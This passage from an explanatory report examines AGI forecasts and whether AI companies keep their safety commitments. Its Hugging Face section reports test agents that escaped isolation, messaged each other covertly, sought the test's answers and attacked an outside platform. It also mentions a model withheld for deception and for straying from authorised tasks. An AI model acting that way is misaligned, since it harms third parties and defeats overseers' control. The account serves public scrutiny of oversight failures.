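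In the month of the change, Brockman said he personally thought AGI had arrived, and so did Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia. According to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), neither man gave a definition, a test or a threshold. Even a good test could give different results depending on how it was run. On ARC-AGI-3, in which an AI has to work out the rules of unfamiliar environments without instructions, Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard testing software and 99.9 percent with software that preserved its reasoning between requests. Within days of Brockman's remarks, TMTPost's *OpenAI 称年底实现 AGI* reported that an OpenAI executive put the company 80 percent of the way to AGI. Under the October 2025 terms, a panel might have had to decide whether billions of dollars in payments should stop while OpenAI's own leaders disagreed about whether AGI had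 arrived.

Two rich companies with excellent lawyers tried a profit test and then a panel, and ended up with dates and a cap. Their experience is good evidence against tying payments or rights to AGI. It is much weaker evidence against planning for advanced AI, because safety frameworks set thresholds for particular abilities, such as breaking into a well-defended network.

The term "AGI" still matters in OpenAI's mission, which is the only thing its directors may consider in safety decisions. A vague duty can work if someone independent interprets it case by case, as happens with the duty to take reasonable care. Vagueness is a bigger problem in a trigger, which has to take effect on a particular day.

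### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, accept that AI matters but deny that it will transform society suddenly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they compare it to electricity and the internet. Researchers may invent methods quickly, but companies have to build products, and people have to change their habits, workplaces and laws before those products have much effect. Adoption is slowest in fields where mistakes can kill people.

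They therefore prefer resilience, the ability to absorb many kinds of harm and recover, to plans based on a prediction. They also warn that drastic measures against superintelligence could backfire if AI turns out to be a normal technology. For example, confining the strongest models to a few companies would concentrate power and leave everyone exposed if one failed.

Some evidence supports these objections. Sarma and colleagues cite research from Denmark that found minimal effects on the labour market through early 2024. In a randomised trial by the research organisation METR, experienced programmers took 19 percent longer when they used the AI tools of early 2025, although they believed the tools had made them 20 percent faster. AI has improved so much since then that the 19 percent figure is mainly of historical interest, but the programmers' misjudgment should still worry any board that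 judges its AI tools by asking employees whether they help.

The statistics cannot settle the argument, though. Companies often have to reorganise before they benefit from a new technology, so a period with little measurable effect could come before either a slow spread or a sudden one. Very capable AI might also remove some of the obstacles itself, by learning how an office works and adapting to it.

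Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the economy, a model that can help to design a dangerous pathogen is a threat as soon as it exists, before anyone has bought it. Sarma and colleagues therefore suggest basing security measures on demonstrated abilities and help for workers on observed economic effects. They add that governments need years to build retraining schemes, so preparation has to start before the job losses do. For companies, this means slow adoption gives a developer little reason to delay security measures, though it may give a bookkeeping firm several extra years to prepare.

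Resilience has the same limit as flexible design, because a company still has to guess what it must withstand. For example, having staff who can run the payroll by hand would not protect it from criminals who use AI to impersonate its clients.

### Plans that outlast their assumptions

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the inventors of modern AI, said people should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better than they did within five years. Hospitals still needed radiologists five years later, and a health system that had taken his advice would have spent a decade or more making up the shortage. Detailed plans carry this danger even when the forecast behind them is partly right, because managers hire people and sign contracts based on a plan, and those hires then have reasons to defend it.

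Sarma and colleagues have a similar worry about "trip wires", indicators that would automatically set off a response. AI has already passed professional examinations and mastered tests that were meant to stay hard for years, without any single milestone changing policy much. Thresholds are hard to choose in advance, people dispute their importance when AI reaches them, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody foresaw. Sarma and colleagues would use indicators to structure a continuing assessment, without committing anyone to a particular response.

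That advice conflicts with the reasoning behind safety frameworks, whose supporters want companies to make commitments before they come under pressure to release a model. If directors are free to reconsider everything when a model crosses a threshold, those who want to release it will usually conclude that circumstances have changed.

A company can avoid both hasty decisions and early commitment to a particular safeguard by deciding in advance when to pause a release, but not what remedy to use. Suppose its rule is that a model which breaks into a test network stays unreleased for 30 days while people outside the product team decide what to do. The company only has to assume that a month's delay does less harm than a hasty mistake, not predict a year ahead which safeguard will work. It can also repeal the rule later without having rebuilt anything around it. Sarma and colleagues recommend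 milder triggers like this, which would make planners revisit their assumptions. One of their examples is AI that can finish a weeks-long software project on its own.

### Lazar's technological horizon

Lazar has given the fullest defence of looking ahead. In a 2025 essay he argues that ethicists have most reason to work in advance on a technology that meets four conditions:

- It is advancing rapidly.
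- Little time may pass between a discovery in research and its use throughout society.
- The best and worst possible outcomes are far apart.
- People have some means of influencing the outcome beforehand.

He thinks it is clear that AI is advancing rapidly and could turn out very well or very badly. He also thinks people are unusually able to influence it, since a developer can change how its model behaves, while an ethicist cannot adjust the side effects of a new drug.

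Lazar disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about the speed of adoption. Google's search method took about five years to go from its founders' doctoral research to hundreds of millions of users. By 2010, a new technique for predicting which links people would click could go from an academic conference to 700 million Facebook users within months. The companies that develop or finance AI also own much of the software that offices already use, so they can deliver a new model as an update. Lazar expects some uses to lag, but others could change almost overnight.

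To limit speculation, he would stay within a "technological horizon", the range of possible worlds that people can understand reasonably well from what they know about present AI and institutions. Within it, he asks what dangers and opportunities a plausible extension of today's systems would create in a society much like today's, without trying to predict how everything will turn out.

His main example is AI agents, which might stall for years because they are unreliable, match a competent office worker at a computer, or far surpass one. Even without knowing which will happen, we can see that agents supplied by the big platform companies would tend to give those companies more power. Designers can work against that tendency now, even though other forces might turn out to be stronger.

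Lazar cites discriminatory algorithms as evidence that anticipating harms works. Researchers warned that careless use of machine learning would disadvantage minorities, showed how to reduce the problem, and campaigned against systems they thought nobody could fix. The harm so far has been smaller than a reader of their work might have feared, and Lazar gives the warnings much of the credit.

Lazar may be right about the researchers who intervened, but nobody can observe what would have happened without them. Some of the most influential work also dealt with products already on sale. *Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested three commercial programs that classified faces as male or female. The programs misclassified up to 34.7 percent of darker-skinned women and at most 0.8 percent of lighter-skinned men. Buolamwini and Gebru were responding promptly to a fault they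 could measure, which is easier than anticipating one. Lazar partly concedes this when he says that researchers intervened in advance "or at least early".

Lazar's method can answer some of a company's questions about AGI but not others. He suspects that it covers even "transformative" AI, which would rapidly change almost every sector of society. He expects such AI to resemble present systems in design and to come from the companies that lead now, so people can already influence it. But his method also requires a familiar society, which would soon disappear if AI changed every sector. Lazar therefore proposes working forward from the present and tracing how one change leads to the next, which he thinks is more defensible than imagining the world ten years after AGI.

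Speculative planning works much better for the arrival of AGI than for its aftermath. A board can sensibly decide who may use a new model in its first week, what the model may access, and how customers will cope if a government withdraws it. But it cannot work out who will pay for bookkeeping in an economy where most people no longer earn wages, because taxes, prices and the number of businesses would all have changed.

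Lazar makes more modest suggestions for these distant questions. One is to examine the visions companies are already selling. If a developer promises safe superintelligence, a director could ask how voters would control it, since a system might do what its makers intended and still leave the public with no say. Another is to list the assumptions in present institutions that advanced AI would break, such as company law's assumption that people do a company's work. Lawyers could use such a list to decide where to begin if the change comes, though it is not a forecast.

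### What the forecasts show

Forecasters now expect AGI earlier than they used to, but they still disagree by decades. The first four rows below come from the review by Sarma and colleagues, and the last two from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Superforecasters are people with an unusually good record on short-term questions.

| Who and when | Milestone | Median date |
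|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2022 | High-level machine intelligence | 2060 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | High-level machine intelligence | 2047 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Full automation of labour | 2116 |
| Metaculus, a public forecasting site, early 2026 | AGI, by the site's own criteria | About 2033 |
| Experts, spring 2026 | AI better than 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 |
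| Superforecasters, spring 2026 | The same | 2047 |

In the 2022 survey, the date for full automation of labour had been 2164. The Metaculus forecast, which in 2020 was about 2070, has also moved, but it uses a test that is easier to meet than many common definitions of AGI. The institute's panel considered a much harder test and gave its dates on the assumption that AI will pass it this century.

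People inside the industry are more confident. Anthropic's *The AI expectations gap* (2026) reports that 91 percent of the employees who answered a survey in August expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 percent of American adults. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do, so they disagreed mainly about how fast it would improve. Anthropic's employees may know something the public doesn't from working with unreleased models, but they also chose to work there and many own shares, which could bias their forecasts.

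Nobody has a proven record of predicting AGI, because there is no agreed arrival date to check predictions against. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 older predictions about AI, in which experts' forecasts looked no different from those of amateurs or from past forecasts that had failed. Forecasters tended to place AGI 15 to 25 years away regardless of when they made the forecast, though the data were limited.

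Some well-known forecasts predicted AI progress far too early. In 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. More recently, Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the work on the scenario *AI 2027*, moved his estimate for the arrival of AGI from about 2027 to about 2030.

Other forecasts underestimated the pace of progress. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist, commissioned forecasts of how well AI would do on a set of competition mathematics problems a year later. The forecasters expected a score of about 13 percent, and the best model scored 50 percent. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra used trends in computing power to estimate a median date of about 2050 for AGI. Sarma and colleagues report that progress was then faster than her model assumed, and that updated versions give earlier dates. Nordmann's example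 of an incredible future is also less convincing now, since the median expert forecast for a demanding version of human-level AI is 2050.

These cases are too few to prove a rule, but they suggest that recent forecasters have tended to underestimate AI's technical progress, while the boldest predictions about replacing human workers have so far come too early.

### What a board can conclude

A board should not plan around a median date for AGI, because forecasts with the same median can give very different chances of it arriving in the next ten years. Suppose the median is 2050 and AGI, if it has not yet arrived, has the same chance of arriving each year. The chance would be about 13 percent within five years and 25 percent within ten. The panel's own figures might imply lower chances, because they assume that AGI comes this century. Another forecaster with the same median might think AGI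 almost impossible before 2040. A company about to sign a ten-year lease needs to know the chance within ten years.

Averaging the dates doesn't help either, because the forecasts concern different milestones. Directors also can't expect to settle the matter by commissioning more research. Sarma and colleagues found that people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions. Such disagreement isn't evidence that AGI is far away or that the odds are fifty-fifty.

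Directors can conclude that AGI within their planning period is a serious possibility, and that they may not become much more certain before they have to act. This favours measures they can finish quickly. If the shortest forecasts are right, a five-year programme to rebuild the company will come too late, but a contract that lets the company change suppliers could be ready within months.

The pace of model releases affects how often a board should review its assumptions about AI. In late 2025, four leading developers released major models within 25 days. A board that reviews its assumptions once a year could spend most of that year relying on a description of systems its staff no longer use.

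## Whether company commitments hold when tested

A plan for AGI is useful only if the company still follows it when doing so hurts its business. Companies have been making promises about advanced AI since at least 2014, and by December 2026 many of those promises had been tested. Some failed because nobody had the power to enforce them. In other cases somebody had the power but did not use it, or used it so badly that the company ended up no safer. The difference matters when designing a board, because extra legal powers help overseers who lack them but not those who never hear about the problem, and they make reckless overseers more dangerous.

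### Google's ethics boards

When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, DeepMind's founders obtained promises that an ethics board would oversee their technology and that nobody would use it for military purposes. Google never published the names of the board's members, and by published accounts they met only once, in 2015. DeepMind's leaders then spent years asking for a separate legal structure with independent directors, until Google ended the talks in 2021. In February 2025, Google also dropped its 2018 public pledge not to develop AI for weapons. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and his colleague James Manyika explained the change by saying that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead.

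When the founders sold the company, they gave up the votes that might have let them hold Google to the deal. Their lack of power supports the argument for writing a company's mission into its legal documents instead of relying on a promise between executives.

Google closed its outside AI council in 2019, before it could be tested. The council's eight members were due to meet four times that year and could only advise. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one of them, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her views on transgender people and immigration. Google said the council could not work as intended in that climate. The power to veto products would not have kept the council open, because the employees whose work it was supposed to discuss did not accept its members.

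### OpenAI's board dismisses Sam Altman

OpenAI had promised that a nonprofit board, which could dismiss the chief executive, would put humanity ahead of investors. On November 17, 2023, the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft, which had offered to hire them. Many were expecting to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion. Investors also pressed for Altman's return. He returned within four days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left.

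An independent review attributed Altman's removal to a breakdown in trust, as Stokel-Walker notes, though people often describe it as a fight over safety. The law firm WilmerHale conducted the review for the new board and finished in March 2024. According to OpenAI's published summary, WilmerHale found that the old directors had acted within their powers, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. The directors had also acted quickly, without a full inquiry and without warning the people most affected.

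Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. If she is right, the board's trust in Altman was hard to separate from safety, because part-time directors depend on the chief executive for much of what they know about a model's dangers.

Fried and Reiter treat the episode as a case of guardians going too far. The directors did use their power badly. They gave the public one vague phrase, had no evidence ready to publish, and had not won over the senior staff. But they had less power than the legal documents suggested, because they could dismiss Altman but not stop the employees from leaving with him. Defenders of investor control can fairly cite the case as a warning about unaccountable directors, but it is poor evidence on whether a board can stop a dangerous model, since these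 directors were not trying to stop one.

### The teams that OpenAI closed

In July 2023 OpenAI made an unusually measurable promise. It set up a "superalignment" team to work out how people could control AI much smarter than themselves, and promised the team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then. The work was supposed to take four years, but after ten months both of the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. Leike wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind", and SiliconANGLE (2024) reported that the other members had either resigned or joined other teams. Fortune reported at the time that the team had never received the promised computing power. OpenAI said it was spreading the work across its research groups.

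Team leaders who don't get the computers they were promised can complain or resign, but they can't force the company to provide them. A company that wanted such a promise to be binding could have let a board committee check the allocation every quarter and publish the figure.

In October 2024 OpenAI also closed its AGI Readiness team, which advised on how well the company and the world were prepared for AGI. Its head, Miles Brundage, left and wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading developer was ready. In March 2025 he accused OpenAI of "rewriting history" about its cautious release of GPT-2, an early model, in 2019. Fortune (2025) reported that he thought the company's new account of its approach favoured releasing a model unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger.

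*OpenAI Report Card*, which critics of the company published in October 2026, lists two more closed teams, Mission Alignment and Preparedness. A company that closes a team can continue its work elsewhere, but it loses managers whose main job is to argue for safety when other managers want to launch a product.

OpenAI's board-level oversight became stronger in the same period. In May 2024 the board set up a Safety and Security Committee with Altman among its leaders (OpenAI, 2024). Observers doubted that a panel of insiders would be independent. That September Altman left the committee, and OpenAI announced in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) that it would become an independent oversight committee chaired by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. The attorneys general gave the committee firmer powers a year later. Outside pressure thus helped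 turn a weak committee into one that could halt a release.

### The theory of amoral drift

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a student note in the Harvard Law Review, offers a general explanation of why companies retreat from such promises. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales coined the term "amoral drift" in 2017 for something that can happen in a takeover.

Suppose a company's shares are worth $100 if it keeps a river clean and $110 if it pollutes, and every shareholder would give up $20 a share to protect the river. A buyer who intends to pollute offers $105. Each small shareholder reasons that one person's decision won't change the outcome, and sells for the extra $5. Enough of them sell for the buyer to take control and pollute the river, even though protecting it was worth four times the extra $5 to each of them.

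A mission guardian can block a takeover like this one, but the note argues that AI companies may still drift from their missions because they depend on people who control scarce resources such as talent, money and computing power. The employаees' revolt at OpenAI fits this explanation. No single employee could have brought Altman back, but together they could threaten to resign and leave the company without staff.

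OpenAI's later history also fits. The company gave up its cap on investors' profits in October 2025, and SoftBank completed a $41 billion investment two months later, according to Claims Journal (2026). Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, points out that the word "safely" has disappeared from the mission. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the word had appeared in tax filings and the new wording is close to that of the 2018 Charter. The restructuring also required directors to consider only the mission in safety decisions, which matters more than the change in wording.

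The law professor Maroussia Lévesque reaches a similar conclusion from a wider comparison in *Public Good or Private Gain?* (2026). Google is an ordinary company, OpenAI has had three legal forms, and Anthropic has a trust, yet she finds that all of them favour financial interest when it conflicts with other aims. She attributes this to the cost of training and running AI. A company that must keep raising money has to keep investors interested, whatever its charter requires.

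The claim that companies drift from their commitments cannot be disproved if every concession counts as evidence of drift and every sacrifice as merely delaying it. A fairer test is whether a company gives up something valuable that its customers or investors want, and for how long. By that standard, the evidence from 2025 and 2026 is mixed.

### How the safety frameworks changed

Both OpenAI and Anthropic have rewritten their safety frameworks while building more dangerous models. These are the most important changes.

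| Date | Company | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Drops persuasion from its short list of dangers, and may relax safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without them | Weaker |
| May 2025 | Anthropic | No longer requires its main security standard to stop sophisticated insiders | Weaker |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Makes its strictest safeguards depend on rivals, and adds Risk Reports and public goals | Weaker on stopping, stronger on disclosure |
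| May 2026 | OpenAI | Publishes a second, narrower framework for its legal duties | Disputed |
| August 2026 | OpenAI | Requires monitoring of all training and tests in which its more capable models use tools | Stronger |

Anthropic made its May 2025 change about a week before it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that security standard. The narrower standard may be sensible, since few companies could stop a skilled employee with access to a model's weights from stealing them. But a company that weakens a standard just before it has to meet it gives outsiders good reason for suspicion. With the same release, Anthropic also kept a demanding promise. It applied stricter safeguards to Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model was capable enough to need them, though it had not established that it was.

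The February 2026 revision gave up more, because it dropped Anthropic's promise to pause regardless of what its rivals did. Anthropic's reason was that pausing alone would let careless rivals set the pace. That reason may well be sound, but it was just as sound in 2023, when the company made the promise. Since then, competition had become fiercer and the promise harder to keep. The people bound by the policy could also change it, so they did not have to break it.

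California can penalise OpenAI for breaking its May 2026 Frontier Governance Framework, but a September 2026 report by Not For Private Gain called that document a watered-down version of OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework. It omits the promise to stop developing a model that reaches a Critical level, and it largely covers models that OpenAI releases, while the older framework also covers internal ones. Its only commitment on outside testing is that OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input".

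OpenAI replies that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach and includes practices that go beyond the law, while the new document addresses particular legal requirements. Both accounts can be right, because OpenAI may intend to keep all its older promises even though it now risks a penalty only for breaking the narrower ones in the new document.

OpenAI and a watchdog group, the Midas Project, had already disagreed about what the older promises meant. In February 2026 the group accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, which the company rated High for cyber ability, without the safeguards against misalignment that its framework required, and said this also broke California law. OpenAI denied it. It said the framework's wording was ambiguous, and read it as requiring those safeguards only when a model combined High cyber ability with the ability to work on its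 own for long periods. The narrower framework appeared three months later. The timing doesn't prove a motive, but it suggests that a company will write its commitments more cautiously once a court might read them.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic had a contract with the US Department of Defense worth up to $200 million. The company did not allow the military to use its model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that choose and attack targets without a person involved. In early 2026 the department demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. The defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, set a deadline of February 27 and threatened to label Anthropic a risk to the military supply chain.

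Dario Amodei refused. President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth applied the label. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures. But in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation.

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the deadline. Altman said it contained the same two limits. A few days later OpenAI tightened the wording, and Altman admitted that the rushed deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy".

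In Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Pentagon Standoff Shows Why AI Company Design Matters* (2026), the law professors Ofer Eldar and Mark Ørberg attribute the difference to the companies' legal forms. Anthropic exists to develop AI safely, so its directors can't easily justify a doubtful contract by citing the revenue. OpenAI now sends part of its profits to a foundation that funds medical research and other good works, so its directors can present a military contract as income for charity. Eldar and Ørberg also note that Anthropic's investors could in principle have rewritten the trust, but that nothing in the clash suggests they can use this power to direct ordinary business.

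The explanation is plausible, but it rests on one dispute between two companies. Amodei announced the refusal, and there is no public account of the trustees having to insist on it. A determined chief executive at an ordinary company could have done the same. The case is better evidence that Anthropic's structure did not prevent an expensive act of principle. It is also unclear whether OpenAI's structure affected its decision, because OpenAI has not said whether its safety committee reviewed the contract.

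Anthropic made a real sacrifice, though the contract itself was small. The $200 million would have been about 0.6 percent of the $33.2 billion the company took in during the first nine months of 2026. The supply-chain label was the greater danger, because military contractors who used Claude might have had to stop using it.

In the week of the deadline, Anthropic also published the revision that loosened its promise to pause. It kept its limits on what customers may do with its model, which it could enforce alone, but gave up a promise whose value it thought depended on what its rivals did. Neither Lévesque's claim that financial interest always wins nor simple faith in Anthropic's mission explains both decisions.

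### The attack on Hugging Face

In its Preparedness Framework and elsewhere, OpenAI had promised to test dangerous abilities under controlled conditions and to monitor its models closely. In July 2026, its agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face while taking a very difficult test of hacking ability in environments that should have been isolated. They found ways to message each other and reach the internet, and went looking for the test's answers. Roughly 1,200 agents exchanged messages, and about 700 joined the attack.

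OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the report by Not For Private Gain describe a series of missed chances to stop the incident.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board, and others reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know how serious this was |
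| June 27 | Staff linked suspicious activity to the hacking test | They advised that stopping the test "was not required" |
| July 4 | The agents' activity crashed an internal service | It repaired the service and resumed testing within days |
| July 11–13 | Agents broke into Hugging Face | It did not notice |
| July 16 | Hugging Face disclosed the attack, without knowing who was behind it | It had not yet made the connection |
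| July 19–20 | A security alert flagged unusual activity | It began stopping the tests, and traced the attack to its own agents |

OpenAI had monitoring software that checks a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but did not run it on these tests. The company later found that the current version of the software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI had also left out protections it gives customers. When it repeated the test with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software, the model's tendency to attack computer systems fell by a factor of more than 100.

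So the main failure was that people did not use power they already had. Any of several managers could have stopped the test in June, though this would have caused some delay. OpenAI has since written clearer rules on when staff must report a concern and who may stop or restart a run. Those rules address the right weakness, because the people who saw the warning signs in May and June were not the ones who understood them.

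The Preparedness Framework did little to prevent the attack. Most of its checks concern models that OpenAI plans to release, and OpenAI never meant to release the research model that led the attack. The framework's rules on internal use might have covered that model, but nobody seems to have treated a test as a use that needed its own safeguards.

The framework had more effect in August, when OpenAI could not rule out that its next model, Astra, had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. (Astra had no part in the break-in.) OpenAI slowed Astra's development and stopped internal work that did not meet stricter security rules, as the framework required, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). This is good evidence that a threshold can change what a company does.

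But OpenAI had also promised to describe the safeguards for Critical models before any model reached that level. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI designated Astra Critical on September 1 without having done so. The company had restarted its largest training run four days earlier, and it launched Astra later in September. By then it had added monitoring and isolation, which may have been good enough. Still, OpenAI was choosing its safeguards while the model was awaiting release, which is the situation that thresholds are meant to avoid.

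### OpenAI's safety committee

Kolter's committee had used its power before the attack. In May 2026, he testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". The committee's requests for more information had delayed other models too, and he said it had met no resistance. This partly answers Robert Weissman's charge that the nonprofit's control was "illusory". But OpenAI has not said which models the committee delayed, for how long or why, so outsiders can't tell whether the delays prevented serious harm or were only procedural.

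The committee's role in the Hugging Face affair is also unclear. A spokesperson told Fortune in July that it was overseeing the company's review, but nobody has said publicly whether it heard about the agents' behaviour in May or June. If it did not, it could not have used its legal power to demand changes when they were needed. Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the committee had its own staff, although the restructuring agreement entitles the nonprofit to the people and resources it reasonably needs. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the for-profit company "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization".

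On September 9 OpenAI added Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher, to the foundation's board and to the committee. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) estimated the risk of people permanently losing control of AI at 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over three years, and said that most people could die if that happened. He did not think that OpenAI or the rest of the industry was on track to make that risk acceptable. Companies rarely give such a critic a say over their products, and few directors have his knowledge.

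*OpenAI Report Card* is critical. The agreement with California required a second director who sat only on the foundation's board, and Christiano joined about six weeks before the deadline. Nine of the foundation's 11 directors still sit on both boards. The report also lists deals between OpenAI and companies in which its leaders own shares, including a $20 billion contract with the chip maker Cerebras, in which Altman, Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo all had stakes. Directors with such interests may judge every case honestly, but they were supposed to be the people least motivated by money.

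Christiano asked the world to judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". Most of OpenAI's promises to the attorneys general are hard to judge by that standard. In September, Not For Private Gain reviewed 20 of them and found that OpenAI had clearly kept five, such as staying in California and leaving the Charter on its website. It presumed that OpenAI had kept eight more, mostly because there was no sign to the contrary, and found that it had partly kept one. It listed three as possibly broken, including the duty to consider only the mission in safety decisions, and could not yet judge the other three.

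A public report on OpenAI's progress towards its mission could settle some of these questions. The agreement requires one at least every year, and OpenAI had not published the first by September 2026, when it was nearly due. The coalition wants OpenAI to disclose in the report when the committee intervened, what the committee knew about the attack, and how many people work for the committee. A report that concentrated on the foundation's grants would technically comply with the agreement without answering the important questions.

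### A model held back, and a lawsuit

Later in September OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks people had authorised. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

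OpenAI gave up a finished product during fierce competition, which counts against the view that financial interest decides every case. It probably lost little by doing so, because a replacement followed within weeks. The decision may also have been in its own interest, since California had announced an investigation of the company that month and another incident would have been very damaging. Supporters of outside enforcement could reasonably argue that the threat of a lawsuit helped the company keep its own rules.

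California sued OpenAI on November 16. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable", that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, and that it put growth ahead of safety. The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation by sending little more than public blog posts and redacted messages. The company told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during tests, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

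OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the state was singling out one company over a challenge that every major laboratory had identified. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that he also pointed to OpenAI's published technical and independent reports and its stronger safeguards. He has a point about the other laboratories, since Anthropic and Meta have both admitted that their models broke into outside systems during tests, though Not For Private Gain considers OpenAI's case the most serious. OpenAI was also unusually open about the attack once it discovered it. But the gap between 27 and 80 is hard to reconcile with a claim of full transparency, unless most of the undisclosed incidents were trivial.

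The state named the OpenAI Foundation as a defendant alongside the company, so the body that is supposed to guard the mission now has to answer for the company's conduct. The case rests on laws against unfair competition and public nuisance, which apply to any business in California. A court could impose up to $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If it counted each of 80 incidents once against each defendant, the total would be $400,000, a tiny sum for OpenAI, but it could count violations differently and reach a much larger one. The state also wants any profits from the alleged violations and, more importantly, a court order to change how the company works, which would be a commitment OpenAI could not rewrite by itself.

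### Anthropic sells its shares to the public

Anthropic became a listed company three days after California sued OpenAI. It had promised that its trust would still choose most of the directors after the listing. The company clearly needed money. Lévesque cites a company filing that shows an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion for the first nine months of 2026.

The promise survived on paper, but the trust was slow to replace the director who had resigned in May. The trustees may have had a good reason, such as a careful search. But for at least four months, while Anthropic prepared to make the largest decision in its history, they did not use their power to appoint a director, which the design depends on.

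The first test after the listing came eleven days later, when Amodei announced the pause on releasing new advanced models. An ordinary company with new shareholders would rarely announce that it was holding back its best products. But Anthropic could still sell its existing models, and the trust did not have to overrule anyone because the chief executive ordered the pause himself.

A long pause would be a much harder test. If it cut Anthropic's revenue by a tenth from the third-quarter level of $16.8 billion, the company would lose about $1.7 billion in revenue every three months, more than its operating loss for the first nine months of the year. Employees' and shareholders' stock would fall in value while rivals took the company's customers. If Amodei then wanted to resume releases before the safeguards were ready, the trust's directors would have to decide whether to stop him.

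## Whether one company's restraint achieves anything without rules for all

If Anthropic held its best models back for a year, its rivals could use the year to overtake it. Critics of acting alone think this is all that restraint would achieve. They expect customers and researchers to leave the careful company, and the most powerful models to belong to people who worry less about what those models might do. Anthropic gave much the same reason when it withdrew its promise to pause regardless of its rivals. Defenders of restraint think a careful company can change how its rivals behave.

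### A race between two companies

In a hypothetical example of the dispute, companies A and B have each finished a similar model, and each can release it now or wait three months to build better safeguards. Sales will total $20 billion. If both release at the same time, they get $10 billion each, but if only one waits, it gets $7 billion and the other gets $13 billion.

A disaster would cost each company $100 billion in lost business and new restrictions, whichever of them caused it. The chance of a disaster is zero if both wait, 5 percent if one releases now and 6 percent if both do, because a second dangerous model adds little risk once the first is out. The table shows each company's expected payoff, in billions of dollars, after subtracting the expected cost of a disaster.

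| | B waits | B releases now |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | A 10, B 10 | A 2, B 8 |
| **A releases now** | A 8, B 2 | A 4, B 4 |

Waiting gives A 10 rather than 8 if B also waits, but 2 rather than 4 if B releases now. Restraint therefore benefits A only if B waits too, and A should wait only if it thinks B is more likely than not to do the same. Outside checking helps even without penalties. If evaluators inside both companies can confirm every week that the other is still waiting, neither has to guess, and either can respond quickly if the other cheats.

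A larger reward for releasing first changes the problem. If the early company takes $17 billion of the sales and the late one takes $3 billion, a company that releases alone gains $12 billion and one that waits alone loses $2 billion. Each company now does better by releasing, whatever the other does, so each ends up with $4 billion when both could have had $10 billion by waiting. Evaluators who can only observe won't stop this. An expected penalty of more than $2 billion for releasing early would make waiting the better choice if the rival also waits, and one of more than $6 billion would make it the better choice whatever the rival does. A regulator that caught only half of all violations would have to set fines at twice those amounts.

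Restraint by one company still does some good in the first version of the example. If B releases now, A gives up $2 billion by waiting and lowers the chance of disaster from 6 to 5 percent. If a disaster would do $5 trillion of damage, that reduction is worth $50 billion to the world. Critics can reply that B may use its lead to build the next model sooner and more carelessly, which could easily cancel the gain. The example does not include this effect, and nobody knows how large it is.

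### Leading by example

Anthropic's chief executive gives the fullest defence of its strategy in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He describes a "Race to the Top", in which a company shows that a responsible practice is possible and market pressure makes others adopt it. When recruits say they chose Anthropic because of such a practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates have done so.

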